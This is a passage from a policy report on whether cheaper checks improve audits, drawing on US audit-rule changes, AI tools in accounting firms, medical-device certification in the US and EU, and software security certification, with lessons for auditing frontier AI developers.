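The ratings study involved more competition but no fall in the cost of the work. A 2007 change to US audit rules provides evidence on cost. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required larger listed companies to have an outside auditor check their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. These checks began in 2004 and cost more than expected. In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, replaced its original standard for them, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), with the less detailed AS 5. Auditors could now concentrate on the riskiest areas, skip many routine tests and rely more on the company's own checks.

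In a survey by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2009), the average fee for a control audit fell by 21% soon after the reform, from $821,000 to $652,000. The total cost of complying with the rules, including staff time, fell by 19% to $2.33 million. Costs also tend to fall as companies gain experience, but experience can't explain the whole drop, because companies in their second year of control audits had lower costs after the reform than second-year companies had before it.

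Treasury & Risk's *SOX costs drop, overall audit costs rise* (2008) describes a survey of 185 companies that spent 5.4% less on outside control audits in 2007 but more on audits overall. *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing* found that fees under AS 5 were lower on average than under AS 2 and, unlike the earlier fees, matched each client's risk of fraud. Auditors may therefore have moved some effort from safe companies to risky ones, as the regulator intended.

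It is harder to tell whether the cheaper audits were worse. Chiu and Chou (2018), in *Do Both SOX 404 and AS5 Reduce ICFR-Disclosure Errors?*, looked at companies that later restated their accounts, correcting errors in figures they had already published. Such errors suggest that the company's controls were weak at the time. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts, which include each company once for every year of accounts.

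| | AS 2 | AS 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reported weak controls | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| Companies that later restated their accounts | 16.9% | 9.8% |
| Restating companies that had reported sound controls | 71.5% | 88.6% |
| Other companies that reported weak controls | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Companies with a clean control report that later restated | 13.1% | 8.9% |

On this measure, the detection rate fell from 28.5% to 11.4%. Chiu and Chou found that the odds of a restating company having reported sound controls were about four times as high under AS 5, even after adjusting for differences such as size and profitability. False alarms also fell, which suggests that auditors and managers had become slower to call any weakness serious.

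Yet investors had slightly more reason to trust a clean report than before. Only 8.9% of companies with clean reports later restated their accounts, compared with 13.1% under AS 2, because restatements had become less common overall. That fall could reflect better accounts, since companies may have improved their controls during the first, expensive years of compulsory audits. It could also reflect weaker checking, since auditors who look less hard may find fewer old errors to correct. Errors from the last years of the study, which ended in 2010, also had less time to come to light.

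Other evidence on AS 5 is also mixed. PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits under the new standard and found that in 15% of them the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on controls. But Chiu and Chou cite a study by Wang and Zhou that found no decline in audit quality. AS 5 saved money mainly by requiring less work, so it resembles the hypothetical Firm B more than Firm A, although it directed auditors to cut the least useful tests first. AI tools could instead make the same tests cheaper.

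### AI in financial audits

Audit firms began hiring AI specialists in the early 2010s to look for unusual transactions, match invoices with payments and assess risks. In 2022, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues published early evidence on the effects of this hiring. They used the career profiles of more than 310,000 people at 36 US accounting firms to measure how many AI specialists each firm employed. AI specialists rose from 0.08% of staff in 2010 to 0.37% in 2019.

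An increase of one standard deviation in the growth of an audit firm's AI staff over three years was associated with a 5% lower likelihood of a restatement by its clients. Fees were 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three. The number of accounting staff fell by 7.1% over four years, mostly among junior accountants. The improvement in quality was linked to the auditors' AI staff, not their clients'.

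These results fit the hopeful prediction that cheaper audits can also be better. But nobody assigned AI specialists to firms at random, and well-run firms may both hire more of them and do better audits for other reasons. The data also end before audit firms widely used language models, so they provide little evidence about tools that can read contracts or board minutes.

Newer research raises doubts about using restatements to measure audit quality, as Fedyk and colleagues did when they counted fewer restatements as a sign of quality. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing* examined US companies that adopted AI themselves between 2010 and 2022, and found no consistent change in their audit fees. Fees fell when companies used AI to improve their internal processes. When companies built AI into their products, their accounts became more complex and auditors examined them more closely. These companies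 were more likely to restate their accounts but no more likely to have seriously misstated them, which suggests that auditors were catching more errors.

Audit firms should be able to use their own records to find out whether automated tools improve audits, but few seem to have tried. For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC asked the six largest UK audit firms how they approve and monitor these tools. All six tested tools before using them, but none formally measured whether the tools improved audits. When firms monitored a tool, they mostly counted how many teams used it, often to manage software licences. The firms answered in 2024, and some were already planning better monitoring.

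The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) presents it as a record of good practice, not a response to poor audits. According to the guidance, firms can't eliminate the risk of faulty output from language models. Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) reports that auditors remain accountable for work they do with AI. Firms that sell AI audits could do the monitoring that the FRC found missing by planting faults and checking whether their audits catch them.

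### Is auditing a ritual?

The British accounting professor Michael Power made the best-known argument that audits can spread without working well. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing had moved from company accounts into hospitals, universities and local government. He attributed this growth mainly to demand for accountability and reassurance, since there was little proof that the audits improved anything. Accounting firms have since expanded further into other fields with products such as SOC 2 reports.

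Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control because they can't easily check the work itself. A hospital auditor might examine whether staff filled in the right forms, which is easier than judging whether patients received good care. The organisation then learns to produce records that auditors can check. Sometimes this paperwork stays separate from the real work and changes little, but in other cases staff put it first and neglect whatever the auditor doesn't measure. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually respond by demanding more audits.

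Control audits are a good test of this argument because they check systems, the kind of auditing Power distrusted. They distinguished companies that later restated their accounts from companies that did not, which an empty ritual would not have done. Before the audits became compulsory, managers assessed their own controls, and only 2.4% of the companies that later restated had reported a weakness. Once outside auditors had to check too, and managers had to document their assessment more formally, the share rose to 21%. Among companies that did not restate, it rose only from 0.3% to 2.4%, and Chiu and Chou found no statistically significant change after adjusting for other differences.

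In the SEC survey, 73% of company executives also said that the rules had improved their internal controls, and 48% said that they had become better at preventing and detecting fraud. Most saw no effect on investors' confidence in their company. If the audits had mainly provided reassurance, one would expect more executives to report greater investor confidence than better controls. These are opinions, however, and most executives who weighed the costs against the benefits thought the costs were higher. Two years later, SEC staff took a more favourable view and concluded that the rules made financial reporting more reliable, according to Claims Journal's *Mid-size Companies Should Comply with Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011).

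Power's thesis is too strong as a description of financial audits, but it explains some of their failures. Even with outside auditors, 79% of companies that restated their accounts had reported sound controls, and those reports may have reassured investors more than they should have. Firms that count how often staff use an AI tool, without checking whether it finds errors, also behave much as he would predict. The Gujarat payment reform shows that an uninformative audit can become informative when auditors' incentives change.

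Power's argument probably applies better to AI than to company accounts. An accountant can compare a reported bank balance with the bank's own records, and a serious error may later force a public correction. If an AI developer has a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an auditor can easily confirm that the document exists and that managers signed it, but finding out whether the policy makes the model safer takes far more work. Cheap tools that read documents could therefore lead to more of the audits he criticised, while cheap tests of the model's behaviour could give auditors something more substantial to examine.

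### Who receives the savings

Clients seem most likely to get a lower fee when they can switch auditors and know that their auditor's costs have fallen. The regulator publicly reduced the required work with AS 5, so every client had a reason to ask for a discount. A more recent example is KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's audit firms around the world. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that it told its own auditor, Grant Thornton, that AI had made the work cheaper, and threatened to find another auditor. The fee Grant Thornton charged fell by 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000.

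Few clients know as much about the cost of an audit as KPMG does. KPMG also argued that its accounts were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew the business, so the discount can't all be attributed to AI. But a survey of European companies published in November 2025 found that average audit fees rose over the previous year in every country but one, while audit firms were investing heavily in AI.

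Some firms may have kept the savings as profit, but rising fees do not prove this because they could also reflect inflation, higher salaries or the cost of the new technology. Fedyk and colleagues found that firms with more AI specialists later earned more in fees per accountant, which is consistent with keeping part of the savings. However, the study did not measure profits, and those firms also had to pay for software and specialists.

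Clients of audit firms that invested in AI had a lower rate of restatements, which is the best evidence that firms spent savings on deeper work. Fedyk and colleagues interviewed audit partners, who said that AI freed staff from routine tasks to concentrate on difficult areas. Auditors have a reason to use the time this way if a missed error could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or a bad inspection. Without those risks, an auditor whose clients can't judge quality would gain more by cutting its costs and keeping the savings, or by lowering its fee to win business.

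### How AI audits differ

Financial auditors face legal claims because courts and regulators can judge their work against detailed standards. An AI auditor that misses a dangerous fault may not have broken any agreed rule about which tests to run, how many to run or what counts as deception. An injured customer would then struggle to prove that the auditor had been careless. The auditor may also owe a legal duty only to the developer that hired it, depending on the contract and the country.

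Inspectors of financial audits can demand an auditor's working papers and see how the auditor reached its opinion. No established inspectorate routinely does this for audits of frontier AI, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if an AI auditor's work became superficial. Companies also publish restatements of their accounts, which researchers can use to compare auditors, though imperfectly. AI developers sometimes correct or withdraw a model, but they do not have to say whether an earlier audit missed the fault.

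A large accounting firm can lose one client without much financial harm, but a specialist AI auditor may have only a handful of clients, like the auditor with 10 other clients in the example above, because there are so few frontier developers. Independent funding solves only part of this problem, because the auditor still depends on the developer for access.

Governments could create standards, inspections and liability for AI auditors, as they did for financial ones. Clear standards would need to come before liability, because without them even careful auditors would face unpredictable claims. Some would then probably refuse to audit frontier developers, just as British accounting firms dropped their riskiest clients. Compulsory audits can also be hard on small companies. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that compliance costs are higher for larger companies "but more burdensome for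 smaller ones". Cheaper auditing tools could ease that burden for small AI developers, unless the rules require so much extra paperwork that it uses up the savings.

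## The history of medical-device checks

For thirty years, regulators of medical devices have tried to make checks cheaper or faster, mostly by letting private firms do part of the work. When private checks were voluntary, American manufacturers made little use of them, because they saved little time or risked uncovering problems. In Europe, private checks are compulsory and manufacturers choose who does them. One European certifier missed a fraud for years, and the stricter rules that followed created long queues. There is less evidence on safety, but in the US the results of factory inspections predicted later recalls.

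### How the US and the EU check devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk. It requires little from bandage makers, while pacemaker makers usually have to run clinical trials. Most devices the FDA reviews fall between these extremes and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same purpose and that any differences in technology raise no new safety concerns. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way.

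Comparing a device with an older one costs much less than a trial, but it is only as reliable as the evidence for the older device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes how gaps in evidence can carry over from one device to the next when each is cleared because it resembles the one before.

In the EU, manufacturers of all but the simplest medical devices hire a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national government has authorised to check devices. No central EU agency approves them. The notified body examines the device's technical file and the manufacturer's quality system, its procedures for designing and making products consistently. The notified body's certificate allows the manufacturer to sell the device throughout the EU.

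### Third-party review in the United States

In August 1996 the FDA began a pilot in which manufacturers could pay a private firm to review a 510(k) application. The firm sent its review and recommendation to the FDA, which made the final decision. Congress then made the programme permanent. According to The Gray Sheet's *510(k) third-party review program*, the pilot had attracted only 32 applications when the permanent version was about to start in late 1998, but the FDA expected 140 a year from then on.

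The third-party review programme's share of 510(k) applications peaked at 9.3% in 2008, or roughly 280 applications, then fell to 2.4% by 2020. 510k Database's *Third-Party Review*, an unofficial count, shows between 54 and 68 a year from 2022 to 2025.

Uptake was low partly because the FDA often repeated the private reviewers' work. In its 2018 plan, *Eliminating Routine FDA Re-Review of Third Party 510(k) Reviews*, the FDA admitted that it had routinely repeated reviews for many types of device. Private reviewers could not see the agency's confidential files on earlier devices, and they lacked the training and mentoring that its own staff received. The law had also let some complex devices into the programme while excluding simple ones that suited it better. The FDA set a goal of repeating no more than 15% of reviews by the end of its 2021 financial year.

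The consultancy Booz Allen assessed the programme for the FDA in 2021. It roughly gauged how often the agency repeated reviews by the share of applications that the FDA put on hold to ask for more information.

| Financial year | Applications put on hold | Days for the private firm's first review | Total days to a decision | FDA target for ordinary 510(k)s (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57% | 102 | 170 | 124 |
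| 2019 | 44% | 104 | 158 | 120 |
| 2020 | 35% | 125 | 185 | 116 |

The FDA had to repeat less work each year, but private review still took longer than the target for applications sent straight to the agency. FDAnews' *FDA Misses Its Third-Party Review Time Goal* reports that total review time fell to 126 days in 2022, when the target was 108. A manufacturer that paid for a private review to save time could easily have been disappointed.

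The holds do not prove that private reviewers were letting bad devices through. Booz Allen found that firms often resolved the FDA's questions with an explanation or justification and no new tests, which suggests that many reviews were poorly written up. The most common problems, such as labelling and performance testing, were also common in applications that went directly to the FDA.

Suppose a full review takes 100 hours and the FDA needs 10 hours to check a private firm's report. If the agency repeats 57% of the reviews in full, it spends an average of 67 hours on each application, so it saves a third of its time. But the private firm has also spent 100 hours, which brings the total to 167. Even if the FDA met its goal of 15%, the total would be 125 hours, compared with 100 if the FDA did the review alone. Delegation of this kind moves costs from the regulator to the manufacturer and raises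 the total.

The 2018 plan included a sensible way to decide how much to trust a reviewer. The FDA would repeat all of a new reviewer's early reviews. After enough good results, it would repeat only occasional reviews, and less often as long as the reviewer did well. After a bad result, it could go back to repeating every review. A regulator could treat AI auditors the same way, although it would need staff able to repeat an audit. An auditor of frontier models would also have far fewer cases on which to build a record than the FDA's private reviewers had.

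Some third-party reviewers were untrustworthy. FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status* lists one firm, Accelerated Device Approval Services, whose recognition the agency withdrew in August 2021 after the firm misrepresented who gave final approval to its reviews.

### Inspections that manufacturers could buy

Congress also tried to reduce what the FDA spent on inspecting factories. Federal law required an inspection every two years for American factories making medium-risk or high-risk devices, but five or six years sometimes passed between visits. A 2002 law therefore allowed a manufacturer with a reasonably good record to hire an accredited private firm to do the inspection. The FDA would read the firm's report and decide whether the factory complied.

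Hardly anyone used this option. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2007) found that private firms carried out only two inspections on their own between March 2004 and October 2006. Over the same period, the FDA carried out up to 277 inspections that might have qualified. Enough firms were willing to do the work, since 23 applied for accreditation in the first year or soon after, some unsuccessfully. But each inspector first had to complete three training inspections alongside FDA staff, and too few manufacturers volunteered to host them. Only 7 of the 16 accredited firms had an inspector ready by the end of the period.

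Manufacturers were reluctant to pay for private inspections partly because the FDA inspected factories for free. Hiring an inspector was also risky, because it committed the manufacturer to an inspection soon, when the FDA might not have come for years. One industry representative asked why manufacturers would request and pay for an inspection that could lead the FDA to close them down. However, a manufacturer could choose the date of a private inspection months ahead, and one visit might satisfy regulators in several countries. One of the two independent inspections covered US, EU and Canadian requirements at once.

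The pattern was the same abroad. Crosse (2008) told Congress in *Medical Devices* that private firms had inspected only four foreign factories under the programme in just over four years. FDA officials estimated that the agency itself inspected foreign makers of high-risk devices every six years and those of medium-risk devices every 27 years. Foreign factories could therefore wait years for a free FDA inspection, and they had little reason to pay for an earlier one.

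The programme is better evidence about demand for audits than about the effects of cheaper ones, since private inspections cost manufacturers more than the FDA's. Manufacturers could have had an official inspection for free, yet the long gaps between visits suited many of them. AI developers that see an audit mainly as a risk may also prefer to be audited rarely.

### One audit for several regulators

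An audit is worth more to a manufacturer if it replaces other audits. In September 2006 the FDA and Canada's regulator started a voluntary pilot in which one inspection could meet both countries' requirements. By May 2008, according to Crosse, the pilot had resulted in two inspections of foreign factories.

A later scheme with the same aim, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, grew much larger, and thousands of factories now take part. It began as a pilot in 2014 and started full operation in 2017. In a single audit, an accredited private firm checks a factory against the rules of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US. The firm repeats the full audit every three years and makes a smaller visit in each year between. The FDA accepts the reports in place of its own routine inspections but can still send inspectors if it suspects a problem.

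Much of the difference seems to be due to Canada, which from January 2019 required the single audit for companies selling all but the lowest-risk devices there. Manufacturers that wanted to stay in Canada had to buy the audit, and could then use it in four other countries at little extra cost. The earlier pilot offered a similar saving without requiring the audit, although it covered only two countries and had little time to grow.

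The single audit saves money by removing repeated work, just as the hypothetical Firm A saved money by automating its tests. Regulators do not have to accept less evidence in return. Auditors must warn the regulators within five working days if they find fraud or a serious threat to public health, so a manufacturer cannot keep the worst findings to itself. If several governments begin to require AI audits, a shared audit could save developers more than any testing tool, because access and expert judgement account for so much of the cost. However, every country would then depend on the same auditor, so a false pass would mislead them all.

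### Certifying companies instead of products

Software posed a different problem, because manufacturers update it far more often than they redesign a pacemaker. In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program to explore whether it could check the company once and then ask for less evidence about each product. The agency would examine how well the company developed and tested software, review new products more quickly, and monitor how they performed in use.

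The FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. The number was small partly because US law requires a federal agency to get special approval before collecting the same information from ten or more organisations. The FDA planned to assemble mock applications using the new method and compare them with its ordinary reviews of the same products.

Pre-Cert ended in September 2022 without showing whether the idea worked. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that the agency could formally try the approach only on new kinds of low- or medium-risk devices, and the nine companies had few of these. It could not require the companies to hand over extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. Any special rules it set for a participant's product would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. The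 FDA concluded that it needed new powers from Congress. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency about this early on.

Anyone designing an AI audit can use a small finding about how FDA reviewers handled summaries of company appraisals. The summaries worked best as either a short statement that the company had passed, which reviewers did not need to examine further, or a detailed report they could study. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. A short statement is safe only if the reader has good reason to trust the appraisal, and Pre-Cert never established that well-run companies made safer software.

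### Shopping for a certifier in Europe

About 80 notified bodies competed for European manufacturers' business in the early 2010s. A manufacturer was not allowed to apply to two of them at once for the same device. But if one asked for too much evidence, the manufacturer could withdraw its application and try another, which might never learn of the first application. This is a version of the private retesting described earlier, except that the manufacturer was looking for a lenient examiner instead of a lucky result. Withdrawn applications left no public record, so nobody can say how often manufacturers did this.

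In the system's best-known failure, a manufacturer deceived its auditor without needing to shop for a lenient one. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its technical file. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived.

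French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then up to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British expert review in 2012 estimated that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, though it found no sign that the gel was toxic. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

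Courts found it harder to decide how much blame TÜV Rheinland deserved. A German patient argued that TÜV Rheinland could have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using the approved gel. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. French courts disagreed for years, until a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The company maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

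TÜV Rheinland largely trusted what PIP told it, as an auditor at AAL-1 would. More visits of the same kind would probably not have exposed the fraud, since PIP could have hidden the silicone each time. A surprise visit or a look at the invoices might have, and neither needed advanced technology. American inspectors had warned PIP in 2000 about serious failings in its manufacturing. This suggests that an examiner with no fee at stake could find serious faults there, though the inspectors were looking at a different product, implants filled with salt water, and might not have caught the later fraud.

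### A fake hip implant

In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested notified bodies by posing as a Chinese manufacturer and seeking approval for an invented metal hip implant. Its design closely resembled one that a real manufacturer had recalled in 2010 because of its high failure rate. At least one notified body, in Slovakia, was prepared to certify the invented implant.

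This was a planted-fault test, which a regulator could also use on AI auditors. It revealed lenience that years of ordinary certificates could not. It did not measure how common that lenience was, because the journalists were looking for a weak certifier and used a single product. They also stopped before anyone had sold a hip implant. But a manufacturer with a bad product could have searched for a weak certifier in the same way, and would have needed only one certificate to sell throughout the EU.

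### Stricter rules and long queues

The EU responded in stages. From 2013 it expected notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and teams from several countries began to inspect the notified bodies themselves. Some lost their authorisation or left the business, and the number of notified bodies fell below 60 within a few years.

A new law, the Medical Device Regulation, followed in 2017 and applied from May 2021. It required stronger clinical evidence, put some products into higher risk classes, and gave expert panels a role in assessing certain high-risk implants. To deter manufacturers from shopping around for a lenient notified body, it also requires them to declare any earlier application that they withdrew or that another notified body refused, and notified bodies must tell one another about withdrawals. These disclosure rules work like a test registry, applied to the choice of auditor.

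The regulation also required new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years, and every notified body had to qualify again before it could issue them. Demand for checks therefore rose as the supply of qualified checkers fell. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. In a survey that year, the trade association MedTech Europe reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before.

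Doctors warned that companies were withdrawing specialised products, including some for children with heart defects, because they sold too few to justify the cost of a new certificate. The EU postponed its deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. *Medical devices*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the repeated extensions to notified bodies' lack of capacity. MedTech Europe's *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) accepts that the regulation strengthened the system but blames it for bottlenecks, fewer available products and heavy pressure on small companies. MedTech Europe represents manufacturers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but the extensions show that governments also saw a problem.

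On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. According to the European Parliament (2025), the aim is to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The main changes, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, would end the requirement to renew certificates every five years, relax the risk classes of certain devices, create faster routes for breakthrough products, and make notified bodies' timetables more predictable.

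The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to the new law. In June 2026 governments supported its aims, including more uniform practice among notified bodies, but still had details to settle, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. Health ministers have since agreed a common position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*). The Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's changes. The full Parliament is expected to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

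TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the association of German testing companies, welcomes parts of the ministers' position but warns that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. The association's members earn fees from those checks, so it has as clear an interest in the outcome as the manufacturers do.

### Do factory inspections predict recalls?

Evidence on outcomes is easier to find in the US, where the FDA publishes records of inspections and recalls. An early assessment, GAO's *Medical Technology* (1992), found that FDA inspections of device makers were too infrequent and often missed problems that emerged later.

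Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, used a larger set of records, covering 2,244 factories over seven years, with 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. They found that a bad inspection was followed by a higher risk of recall, so the inspectors were detecting real differences in quality. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because inspections can identify the riskier factories and still miss many individual faults.

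When the same inspector kept returning to a factory, the inspection results stopped reliably predicting recalls. Whatever the inspection found, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher after the inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggested that managers may relax their standards as they get to know the inspector.

There are other possible explanations. A returning inspector may look mainly at what was wrong last time and miss new problems. The FDA also did not assign inspectors at random, and may have sent the same person back to factories that were already difficult. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about the longer appointments that Duflo and colleagues suggested for auditors of complex businesses.

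*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, gives the researchers' estimate that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That is about $8,000 per recall avoided, assuming that repeat visits by the same inspector caused the extra recalls. An AI auditing agent cannot become friends with a factory manager, but it can become predictable if it asks similar questions every time. Switching between several agents costs far less than flying in a new inspector, so rotating agents may be one of the better uses for cheap auditing.

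### Missing clinical tests and recalls of AI devices

Two studies of AI-enabled medical devices compared recalls with the evidence available when the FDA authorised the device. These devices include machines with built-in AI and software that reads scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

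Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for factors such as medical specialty and FDA clearance date. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies may also sell more units and have more staff to investigate complaints, which would lead to more recalls even if their devices were no worse.

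*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, largely the same population, and found a similar gap in the raw figures. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap became much smaller and less certain once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. For a typical scanner with built-in AI and no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

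The type of product mattered more, with manufacturers recalling 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. A physical machine can overheat or break, and its maker may call the repair a recall, while a software company can fix a fault with an ordinary update. Lee and colleagues counted updates only when the manufacturer labelled them as recalls. AI developers also change their models without announcing every fault they fix, so a count of public corrections would understate the faults in their models too.

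Even a reported study may not be a good one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, but only 4 of the 13 came with details of the study's design. Neither comparison can distinguish a thorough test from a superficial one. The two studies suggest that asking for more clinical evidence is a reasonable precaution, but they do not show that a particular test would have prevented a particular recall.

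### Effort, demands and patient safety

No study in this history measured how hard manufacturers worked on safety before and after a check became cheaper, but their choices of audit give some evidence of their motives. They bought large numbers of audits when they needed one to sell in Canada or the EU, and very few when the main result would be an earlier visit from an inspector. Only companies with fairly good records could use the American inspection programme, so its low uptake can't be explained by the worst companies avoiding scrutiny. Some manufacturers probably ran good internal checks and saw no need for another audit, but the public records do not show how many.

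Regulators' demands followed events more closely than costs. The FDA kept checking work it had delegated, partly because it had reason to doubt the quality. The EU asked for much more after the PIP breast implant scandal and is now preparing to ask for less, because there were not enough qualified people to do all the checks. Cheaper reviews might have let the EU keep the stricter rules without the queues, or might equally have let it add more paperwork before anyone complained. It is impossible to tell which from the European record, because the rules, the number of notified bodies and the political pressure all changed together.

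Recalls are a poor measure of harm to patients. A careful manufacturer that finds and corrects a small fault adds to the count, while PIP's faulty implants weren't counted until someone noticed the fault. A fall in injuries after Europe's 2017 regulation would be just as hard to interpret, because manufacturers withdrew some products. Those devices would harm fewer patients, but some patients would go without a treatment they needed.

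## The history of software security certification

In software security, one part of the checking process has often become cheaper while the rest stayed slow or weak. Tests of encryption code were automated, but vendors still waited about a year for human reviewers. Privacy seals for websites were easy to get because the certifier checked little, and sites with the best-known seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Compliance software made security reports cheaper, and in March 2026 an anonymous writer accused one vendor of mass-producing fake ones. Automated bug-finding has led to far more repairs, because developers could reproduce the bugs and had time to fix many of them.

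### From government reviewers to paid laboratories

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for judging the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required mathematical methods to verify the design. Government evaluators charged vendors nothing, but vendors had to write long documents and often waited years for a rating. Windows NT 3.5 received its rating in July 1995, after Microsoft had released the next version, and the rating covered only computers without a network connection.

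The US, Canada and several European countries then merged their standards into the Common Criteria, first published in 1996. Private laboratories took over most evaluations, and vendors paid them. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes the American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). A vendor listed security claims about its product, chose one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated a price. The laboratory tested the product against the claims, and government staff reviewed the laboratory's work before NIAP issued a certificate.

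The certificate confirmed only that the product met the vendor's claims, which could be modest. One standard set of requirements, for example, called for protection only against "inadvertent or casual" attempts to break in. Microsoft had Windows 2000 certified against those requirements in 2002, at the highest assurance level that other countries automatically accepted, and continued to issue patches for serious flaws. Like the AALs for AI audits, the assurance level described how thorough the check was rather than how secure the product was.

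Most of the demand for certification came from a federal policy that, from July 2002, required national security systems to use evaluated products. The number of certified products rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. A certificate was valid in 22 countries, so vendors did not have to repeat the evaluation in each one. But about ten validators left in the 2005 financial year, and their replacements needed one to two years of training. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), whose funding had fallen sharply, planned to start charging for validation.

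The evaluations led to repairs. NIAP officials told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. If that average held for all 127 certified products, the scheme produced roughly 250 to 380 fixes. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. However, vendors spent about six months preparing documents before testing could start, and if a laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

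Nobody could tell whether certified products were safer than others. NIAP had not collected data on the flaws its laboratories found, partly because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. Buyers also had trouble getting current certified products. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the listed versions were out of date, and Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reports a complaint that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. An agency might have to choose between an older product with a certificate and a newer one with fewer known flaws.

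In 2001 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson warned that vendors would look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest, much as European manufacturers could shop for a lenient notified body. GAO did not measure how strict the laboratories were, so its report can't show how often vendors did this.

Even a demanding evaluation could miss a serious fault. In 2017 researchers led by a Czech university discovered that security chips made by the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years, although the chips were certified at a high level under the Common Criteria. They found the fault by studying keys the chips had produced, and anyone could then test a key for the weakness almost instantly. Estonia had to block the digital functions of about 760,000 national identity cards until their holders updated them.

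Starting in 2009, NIAP replaced vendors' own lists of claims with standard requirements for each type of product, such as firewalls or phones, and specified the tests that laboratories should run. In 2014 the countries in the scheme agreed to accept one another's certificates automatically only if the evaluations used such shared requirements or covered a fairly basic level of assurance. Evaluations became faster and easier to compare, and lenient laboratories had less freedom to skip questions. But laboratories examined the design of most products less deeply and could miss faults that the standard tests didn't cover. AI auditors who agree on a fixed set of tests would face the same trade-off.

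### Automatic tests and a human queue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart run a separate scheme that validates cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect keys. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive data, so vendors that want to sell to them for this purpose have to take part.

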